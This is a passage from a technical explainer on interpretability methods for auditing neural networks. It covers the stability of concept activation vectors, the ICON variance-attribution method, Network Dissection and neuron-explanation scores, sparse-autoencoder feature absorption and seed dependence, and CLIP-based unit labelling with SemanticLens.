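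Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in them. The networks differed in how often their training captions were wrong. The researchers estimated what each network relied on by measuring its accuracy on photos without captions. Every network relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. When fifty online workers used saliency maps instead to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

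In a medical test, the model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors look for. For the mild grade 1, the scores were also fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted it to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

### Why repeated runs disagree

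In the table, changing the random photos moved the score from 0.8 to 0.6, although only photo 2 changed sides. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that this is a general problem. The variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random photos, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. Some photos have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV's direction flips their sign, and each flip changes the count by a whole photo. A score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

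Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random photos among several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting them up, because each run then has a noisier CAV. They use all the photos for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

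Here *m* is the number of photos in the class, τ<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of photo *i*'s sensitivity across possible CAVs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A photo with a sensitivity of zero counts as one half. If τ is 0.4 for every photo in the table, the two scores become 0.73 and 0.62, about half as far apart as before. Averaging several runs is good advice for the original count, and the gradual count makes it mostly unnecessary, so the two papers are compatible. Even a perfectly stable CAV can represent the wrong thing.

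### How the choice of examples changes the result

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used one scene classifier to train CAVs for the same 32 concepts on two photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The CAVs separated the concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. For "bag" it was 0.006. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photos but only 0.5% of the ADE20k photos. They advise choosing concept examples that resemble the model's training data.

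*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) gives another reason why a CAV can separate examples well but point in the wrong direction. A classifier also uses neurons unrelated to the concept if they help cancel out noise. Suppose the first neuron's activation is stripes plus the brightness of the photo, and the second neuron's is brightness alone. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second from the first, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). But adding stripes to a photo changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is (1, 0). If the gradient of the zebra score is (1, 2), the sensitivity is −1 along the classifier's direction and +1 along the true one. The paper's remedy is a pattern-based CAV, which can be as simple as the difference between the two groups' averages. This difference is also quick to compute, and in Wenkmann and Garreau's tests it gave the most stable CAVs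 for a given amount of computing time.

The choice of negative examples also affects a CAV's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier with an AUC of 0.91 and made CAVs for the signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. When the negative examples were random skin images, the CAVs separated the medical concepts with an accuracy of only 50–65%. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to 60–75%. CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80–90% accurate, which Nicolson and colleagues think is because these artifacts are visually simpler. An audit of this model would therefore have much better CAVs for the spurious features than for the valid ones, and a low TCAV score for streaks might only reflect a poor CAV.

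Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a related doubt about explanations that use concepts harder to learn than the class they explain. One method explained the class "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a linear model to recognise than the bathroom itself. It's hard to believe that a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising all of those objects.

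Results can also depend on the layer. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the shape "cross" seemed to count in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next, although the CAVs separated shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. On ImageNet, layers disagreed completely for 2.1% of the concept and class pairs tested, and showed a reasonable amount of disagreement for 14%. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

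### Correlated concepts

Concepts that often occur together, such as ragged borders and large size in skin lesions, are the most serious problem for shortcut audits, because one CAV may represent both. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, controlling which properties occurred together. One class was striped triangles of any colour. When colour and shape were independent, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores for this class across several layers. In another version, where triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also scored high for striped triangles.

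They consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle. That is good evidence that the network didn't need red. But red was a reliable sign of a triangle in this version, so the network may still have used it as extra evidence. TCAV can't show whether it did, because the CAVs for red and triangle partly overlap.

The same thing happens with real photos. Rane and colleagues cite a study of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties appeared almost only on men. The CAVs for beards and neckties were nearly the same. When the researchers used the necktie CAV to steer an image generator, the generator also added moustaches.

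Probes have this problem too. If a brain-scan model relies on sex, a probe may also detect income or body mass index in its activations, only because they correlate with sex. Testing each concept separately will then produce a long list of apparent shortcuts, most of them false.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, analyses all the concepts together. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome that the model predicts. It needs a set of examples that the model wasn't trained on, with a label for every concept. After scaling every variable to the same variance, it works as follows:

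1. Put the activations in one table, *H*, and the concepts and the outcome in another, *C*. Find the mix of neurons and the mix of concepts that vary together most strongly. This is partial least squares, and it chooses weights *u* and *s*, each of length 1, to solve

$$\max_{u,\,s}\ \text{Cov}(Hu,\ Cs)$$

2. Subtract from each table what its own mix accounts for, and search the remainder for another pair of mixes. Stop when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
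3. For each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights in *s*. Add them one at a time, in that order, to a regression that predicts the mix of neurons. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that those before it have not explained.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs, as a share of the layer's total variance:

$$\text{Imp}(c_k) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert\gamma_i\rVert^2\,\Delta SS_{i,k}}{\text{Var}(H)}, \qquad \sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

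ΔSS<sub>i,k</sub> is the variance credited to concept *k* in the third step for pair *i*, and ‖γ<sub>i</sub>‖² converts it from variance in one mix of neurons to variance in the whole layer. The share that no listed concept explains is σ². Because the shares add up to 1, users can compare them between layers, and between categorical and continuous concepts.

Suppose a mix of neurons has a correlation of 0.8 with sex and 0.5 with income, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.6. Separately, sex explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance and income explains 0.5² = 25%, but together they explain only 64.1%. The third step credits sex first because it has the larger weight, so sex gets 64% and income gets the 0.1% it adds, leaving 35.9% unexplained. If the concepts had been tested separately, income would have seemed fairly important.

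### A simulation with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes, generated from a causal model they designed. They defined 100 concepts, 15 of which affected the images. Another 60 correlated with one of those 15 but did not affect the images, and the remaining 25 had no connection to the images. They trained 90 networks and measured each concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that changing the concept would produce. They then gave ICON and seven other methods the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts, and scored each method's error on a scale from 0 (the method recovered the true shares exactly) to 1 (complete disagreement).

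| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Final decision score | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Marginal R² is the variance a concept explains by itself. Partial R² is the explained variance that a regression on all the concepts would lose without it. Partial R² did slightly better than ICON on the model's final score because that score is a single number, which makes ordinary regression reliable. One layer earlier, partial R² needed about 5,000 images to reach the accuracy ICON reached with about 250. Few medical datasets have 5,000 images labeled for every concept.

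Most of ICON's advantage came from ignoring concepts that only correlated with important ones. A correlation of 0.6 made probes rate such concepts 8 to 12 times as high as unrelated ones, but made almost no difference to ICON's ratings. Longer lists of concepts also had little effect on ICON's error. With all 100 concepts, its error one layer before the output was still about 0.20, compared with 0.40 to 0.85 for the other methods.

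The simulation favors ICON in some ways. Rane and colleagues point out that probe and CAV scores are not shares of variance, so part of the error in those scores comes from a difference in scale. The 15 concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, so ICON's rule of giving shared variance to the strongest concept was unlikely to cause much error. The simulation therefore doesn't test how ICON performs when a network actually uses two correlated concepts.

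### Skin images with an added artifact

The next test used skin images from the ISIC 2019 collection. Rane and colleagues trained ten classifiers, pasting a microscope lens artifact into a different share of the melanoma training images for each, from 0% to 90%. The classifier trained with the artifact in 90% of those images gained 7 percentage points of accuracy from it. ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% in the first classifier to 43% in the last. This score is the lens's share of the total importance ICON assigned to nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, excluding the unexplained part.

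The classifier that never saw the lens in training is the more demanding test. The researchers audited it with nine sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%, while two versions of TCAV gave high scores that drifted up and down. The same model therefore seemed to have a shortcut or not depending on the images used to audit it.

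A second artifact, a timestamp, gave similar results. It was absent from all the classifiers' training data, but it often appeared with the lens in the audit images. ICON's scores again stayed below 1%. Standard TCAV scores varied between 0.5% and 11%, and TCAV with pattern-based CAVs gave about 9%, so better directions alone did not remove the false positives.

Comparing layers also helps to distinguish a concept that the network only encodes from one that affects its answer. The lens accounted for part of the variance in the early layers of both a clean classifier and one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, because it was visible in the pictures. In the last few layers, it faded from the clean classifier but still accounted for a large share of the variance in the other classifier, through to the output.

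In these audits, the 18 artifacts and diagnoses explained about a fifth of the variance or less in the hidden layers of both classifiers. At the output, they left about 55% of the variance unexplained for the clean classifier and 42% for the other.

### Two studies of brain scans

Rane and colleagues then applied ICON to two models of brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They didn't know the right answer for these models. They used 30 concepts, including health, income, mental health and scanner settings.

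The first model distinguished weekly or daily binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the model's final score mainly to sex, and almost none of it to binge drinking once sex was accounted for. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked binge drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction highly too. When the researchers retrained the model on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's result. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the original sample was 0.23, so with groups of about equal size, guessing from sex alone would have been right about 61% of the time. The retrained model's accuracy was still 3 points above chance, which suggests that the scans may contain a weak signal of something other than sex.

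The second model estimated a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the model's output to actual age, less than 1% to any other concept, and left 22% unexplained. The probe gave high scores to several other concepts, especially employment status. Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each method, eight distinct concepts in all, and ran two checks on each. They compared the model's error in a group where the concept no longer correlated with age to its error in a matched group where it did. They also tested whether the output still depended on the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts.

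| Concept | ICON | Probe | Change in error (years) | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | not possible | yes |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | yes |
| Alcohol frequency | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | no |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | no |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | no |
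| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | no |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | not possible | no |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant, so the model didn't noticeably depend on any of the six concepts the researchers could test this way. The dependence test identified exactly the three concepts ICON had ranked highest after age, but blood pressure only narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.0065 against a limit of 0.00625), so the match is slightly weaker than it looks. The evidence against the probe's ranking is stronger. Employment status had by far the highest probe score, but retired people are older, so any model that estimates age well will also carry information about employment.

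### Where ICON can mislead

ICON gives all shared variance to the strongest concept, even if its lead is tiny. Suppose two concepts have correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with a mix of neurons and 0.9 with each other. Separately they explain 36.0% and 33.6% of the variance, and together they explain 36.8%. ICON gives 36.0% to one and 0.8% to the other, and a slightly different sample could reverse them. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a concept if a close correlate has a high one. The weights from the first step show which concepts overlap, so a user can see when this might have happened. Rane and colleagues present the rule as a choice that reduces false alarms, not as a way to find the true cause. They recommend following up ICON's results with tests like those they ran on the brain scans.

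Like probes and CAVs, ICON is linear, so it underestimates a concept that no weighted sum can capture. The missing part goes into the unexplained share, along with everything not on the list, and ICON can't separate the two. A large unexplained share is a useful warning, but it doesn't show what to look for.

Testing a model for concepts the user names requires someone to label every concept in every example, though some of this work can be automated. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to decide whether each concept was in a picture and a segmentation model to mark where. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with some units tied to these concepts. They left other units free to learn whatever their list omitted, but had to search through those units by hand to find out what they had learned. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent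 Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) define concepts as patterns in the input instead of directions in a layer, so the same list works for different models.

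## Scoring the match between one unit and one concept

With probes, CAVs and ICON, researchers start from a concept and search a whole layer for it. They can also take one unit at a time and measure how closely its activity follows each concept on a list.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this for image classifiers. They merged five annotated photo collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels. Their method scores a unit as follows:

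1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map, a coarse grid of how strongly it responds at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with those annotated for each concept, and compute the IoU over the whole dataset, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either.

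Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, and labelled it with its highest-scoring concept. A unit that marks few pixels can't get a high IoU for a concept that covers many more, so this cutoff is less lenient than it seems.

Network Dissection also asked online workers whether the labels fit the image patches that activated the units most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to. A unit that tracks a concept missing from Broden gets a low score however clear the concept is.

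Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are worth examining. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures hold the same information, and a network that undoes the mixing gives exactly the same answers. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the network's own units were much easier to interpret than arbitrary directions.

### Two lists of numbers

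Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost all match scores are computed from the same two lists. The activation vector *a* contains the unit's activation on each input, and the concept vector *c* records whether the concept is present in that input. An input may be an image, a pixel or a word. The labels in *c* can come from annotators or from a model's predictions, and a language model can supply them for a concept that exists only as a written description.

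Some scores need a yes-or-no answer to whether the unit is active, so they require a threshold. Let TP be the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present, FP the number where the unit is active without the concept, and FN the number where the concept is present but the unit is inactive. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

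Precision is the share of the unit's active inputs that contain the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit. F1 is high only if both are high. IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so the two always rank units in the same order. (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they use the names precision and recall the other way round.)

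Other scores use the raw activations. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{mean}(a_i \mid c_i = 1) - \text{mean}(a_i \mid c_i = 0)$$

AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it, counting ties as half. Correlation measures how far the two lists rise and fall together, where *n* is the number of inputs, μ is a list's mean and σ its standard deviation:

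$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 100 of them contain the concept. Unit A is active on 50 of those 100 and on nothing else. Unit B is active on 5,000 inputs, including all 100. A third unit is never active. If an active unit has an activation of 1 and an inactive one has 0, the scores are:

| Score | Unit A | Unit B | Silent unit |
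|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.02 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.10 | undefined |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| MAD | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 51% | 99% |

Unit A is a good but incomplete detector. Unit B is nearly useless, since 49 out of every 50 inputs that activate it lack the concept. Yet the two units get about the same AUC and MAD scores. In both scores, Unit B's 4,900 false alarms are divided by the 9,900 inputs that lack the concept, and its perfect recall offsets the resulting false alarm rate of 49%. Accuracy is an even worse measure here, because the silent unit is right about all 9,900 inputs without the concept. Concepts are usually rare in this work, and SAE features are meant to activate rarely, so this imbalance affects most real checks.

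### Which scores pass basic tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores by damaging correct labels. In the missing labels test, they randomly deleted half the labels of a unit's correct concept, which imitates a concept that is too specific. In the extra labels test, they added random labels until there were twice as many, which imitates a concept that is too general. A sound score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. The units came from eight sets of vision and language models, and the researchers also simulated ideal units that matched their concepts perfectly. The table gives the share of real units whose score fell.

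| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only the first four and the area under the precision–recall curve passed, the latter with the concept predicting the unit's activity. For an ideal unit that is active on exactly our 100 inputs, deleting half the labels lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, but lowers AUC only from 1 to 0.9975 when the unit predicts the concept. If the concept were ten times rarer, AUC would fall by 0.00025, too little to count. When the concept predicted the unit, AUC failed the extra labels test instead.

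Precision's failure matters most in practice, because people measure precision when they look at a unit's activating examples and ask whether the label fits. A unit that responds only to cats and dogs gets perfect precision for "animal". The workers' check in *Network Dissection* has this weakness too. A common compromise is to calculate the correlation on a sample of half top activating examples and half random inputs, but this failed both tests on the real units.

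Judging only activating examples is attractive because people need to label far fewer inputs. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate scores over all inputs using importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often and corrects for this in the calculation. This cut costs about 30-fold compared with choosing inputs uniformly at random.

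Passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on units with known meanings, mostly output neurons each standing for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0. Correlation did best with 0.88, F1 and IoU each got 0.81, and precision got 0.67. Correlation probably does better because it uses the full range of activations, which a threshold discards. Cosine similarity got 0.87, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can change it a lot. Hidden units may behave differently from output neurons, so the exact ranking is less certain than the failures in the table.

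### Concepts without a unit of their own

Even a good score can be hard to interpret if units and concepts don't correspond one to one. Unit A got an F1 of 0.67 because it missed half of its concept. A polysemantic unit that responds to all 100 cat pictures and 100 car pictures gets the same 0.67 for "cat". Reporting precision and recall separately distinguishes the two units, and scoring the second against "cat or car" would give it an F1 of 1. But the number of possible combinations of concepts grows very quickly, and with enough of them, some will match a unit by chance.

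SAEs reduce this problem but often create the opposite one, where several features share a concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept that needs no expert labels. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B's activations and looked for the SAE feature closest to the probe. No SAE matched the probes' F1. The SAEs with the fewest active features tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many active features tended to have the reverse.

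One cause of a low score is feature splitting. In one SAE, a feature responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Each alone scores poorly for "starts with L", but together they do well. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, and we can detect it by training a probe on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03.

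Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the probe detected the letter there and the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Switching that feature off affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the probe's "S" direction. So the "short" feature was representing the first letter in place of the "starts with S" feature.

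This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with length 1. To rebuild the activations for "short", an SAE with one feature for each direction must activate both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second feature points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activations alone at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. This gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues proved that this happens when one concept always implies another, and reproduced it in a toy SAE with four features.

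They estimate how common absorption is by dividing the number of absorbed cases by the number of words the probe classifies correctly:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed cases}}{\text{the probe's true positives}}$$

A case counts as absorption only if all the main features for the letter are inactive and one other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, has a much larger effect than the rest. This misses cases where the main feature is weak or several features share the effect, so the true rate is probably higher. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. More training data doesn't reliably reduce it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on up to 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and those trained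 on far less data often had less absorption.

Even when every input that activates a unit contains the concept, the unit can fail to activate on other inputs that contain it, for no apparent reason. Finding these misses requires labels on inputs that don't activate the unit.

### Chess, proteins and names

First letters test a small set of expected features. To find out how well SAE features cover a larger set, researchers need models for which they can list many expected features in advance.

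*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses language models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. The models see only the moves, but they track the board internally. The list of expected features has one entry for each kind of piece on each square, which makes 768 for chess and 128 for Othello. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and calculated two scores. *Coverage* is the best F1 that any single feature achieves for each entry, averaged over all entries. *Reconstruction* measures how well many features together predict the board. For each piece and square, the researchers selected every feature that indicates that piece on that square with a precision of at least 0.95. They predicted the piece whenever any of those features was active, then compared the predicted board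 with the real one.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best SAEs found much of the board, but mostly not as one feature per entry. For example, a feature may respond to a common arrangement of pieces that includes a knight on f3, so it reliably indicates a knight there but misses most of the other positions with one. The probes show that the models represent the board better than the best single matches would suggest. The probes also reconstruct the board better than the SAEs do, so some of the models' information about the board is missing from the SAE features or hard to read from them.

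Proteins offer a much larger list of concepts, because biologists have annotated them for decades in databases such as Swiss-Prot. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared 433 Swiss-Prot concepts with the neurons and SAE features of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Up to 2,548 SAE features per layer had an F1 above 0.5 for some concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Each SAE has over 30 times as many units as the layer it was trained on, so it is fairer to compare the number of different concepts matched, which was 143 for SAE features and 15 for neurons. SAE features from a model with shuffled weights matched none of the Swiss-Prot concepts, although hundreds of these features tracked individual types of amino acid.

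These figures depend on how Simon and Zou counted recall. One feature was active at just two positions in a kind of domain (a functional section of a protein) that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was never active anywhere else, so its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.011 and its F1 would have been 0.02. Simon and Zou counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. Their rule makes sense for a feature that detects a domain from a small part of it. But a high score under this rule doesn't show that the feature marks the whole domain.

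Even with this rule, fewer than 20% of the features received a concept label. *RumiFold* (2026) reports a similar share, 13.7%, for a newer protein model and a list of more than 9,000 concepts. The share for an untrained SAE was 1.1%. Some of the remaining features may be unlabelled because the database is incomplete and the scores treat a missing annotation as proof that the concept is absent. Simon and Zou used some of the apparent false alarms to suggest annotations that Swiss-Prot lacks.

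For ordinary language there is no such list, but researchers can choose a narrow task and construct the expected features themselves. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name to be given as the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value *v* of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average:

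$$u_v = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{attribute} = v) - \text{mean}(a)$$

To change "Mary" to "Anna" inside the model, the researchers subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the one for "Anna". The model then gave the same answer more than 80% of the time as when they replaced the activations with ones from a sentence containing the new value. This is good evidence that the constructed features are close to what the model uses, so an SAE should find something like them.

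The SAEs found many features that matched a name, a position, a combination of the two or a group of names. But Makelov and colleagues found two kinds of failure. Attributes with two values, such as the order of the names, often split into many features with no clear meaning. In one part of the model that uses both names, the SAEs learned features for the answer names but hardly any for the repeated names, although removing either kind of information changed the output by a similar amount. The vectors for the answer names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated names. An expected feature can therefore be missing from an SAE because the model represents something else slightly more strongly in the same place.

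### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's features also depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features.

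Many of the unshared features weren't noise. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and a description of it predicted its activity well, but the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was almost unrelated. With nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. SAEs trained with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

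Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This doesn't contradict the earlier figures, because their SAEs were smaller and their criterion is looser, comparing only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same information in different ways.

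The usual measures of SAE quality don't show how stable the features are. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

If an SAE has no unit for an expected feature, the model may still have that feature, so it is worth trying other seeds. A feature that appears in half of all runs will be absent from three independent SAEs one time in eight. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from the most stable ones, which reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. If the concept has labels, training a linear probe takes less compute than training more SAEs, and in the chess model a probe would have found nearly every piece that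 the SAE features missed.

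## Auditing every unit against lists of valid and spurious concepts

Searching a model for one concept at a time can only find shortcuts that someone thought to search for. In a full audit, researchers sort every unit that the model relies on by whether it matches a valid concept, a spurious one or neither. Dreyer and colleagues automated most of the sorting with SemanticLens, the method they used to audit the "ox" class and the melanoma model. They developed it at Fraunhofer HHI and published the work in Nature Machine Intelligence in August 2025 (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025).

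### Replacing annotators with CLIP

Network Dissection can only recognise concepts that people have marked in its images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the annotators with CLIP. Their method takes any set of images and any list of phrases:

1. Embed the images and phrases with CLIP, and compute how well each phrase fits each image.
2. Record how strongly the unit responds to each image.
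3. Label the unit with the phrase that best fits the images it responds to.

The obvious choice for the third step is the cosine similarity between a phrase's scores and the unit's activations. But this gave only 16% of a ResNet-50's output neurons their correct class name, probably because it puts too much weight on images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead scored each phrase *t* on the 100 most activating images:

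$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x} \log\big(1 + w(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \log p(t)$$

Here *p*(*t* | *x*) is CLIP's probability that the phrase fits image *x*, and the weight *w*(*x*) falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. The last term subtracts how well the phrase fits the layer's neurons in general, so a vague phrase that fits all of them has no advantage. This score gave 95% of the output neurons the right class name.

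Labelling five layers took under 4 minutes, compared with over 4 hours for Network Dissection. The labels for hidden neurons were less reliable. Two evaluators checked the labels of 500 random neurons against each neuron's top ten images and gave them an average score of 0.655, where 1 means every label fits. Online raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.61 for random words. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20–30% of neurons have no simple description.

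### Placing a unit among phrases

CLIP-Dissect uses one activation per image, so it can struggle to separate units whose concepts appear in the same images. A nose neuron and an eye neuron, for example, respond to nearly the same photographs of faces. SemanticLens cuts out the part of each image that the unit responds to:

1. Run a dataset through the model and keep the 30 or so images that activate the unit most.
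2. Crop each image to the relevant part. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) traces the unit's activation back to the pixels, and the crop leaves out areas that score below 1% of the highest value.
3. Embed the crops with CLIP and average the results. The average, ϑ<sub>k</sub>, represents unit *k* in CLIP's space.
4. Embed a phrase, inserted into templates such as "an image of a close up of ___", and compute its cosine similarity with ϑ<sub>k</sub>.
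5. Subtract the similarity between ϑ<sub>k</sub> and the same templates with the blank left empty.

Once every unit has such a vector, users can search the model by typing a phrase or supplying a picture. When Dreyer and colleagues searched an ImageNet classifier for "person", the top results included a neuron for hijabs and one for dark skin. The dark skin neuron contributed to the class "steel drum", which could make the model treat people unfairly. Users can also start from a unit and find the classes that use it. The neuron for Indian people in the "ox" study also mattered for "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", so one unit can encode a shortcut for several classes.

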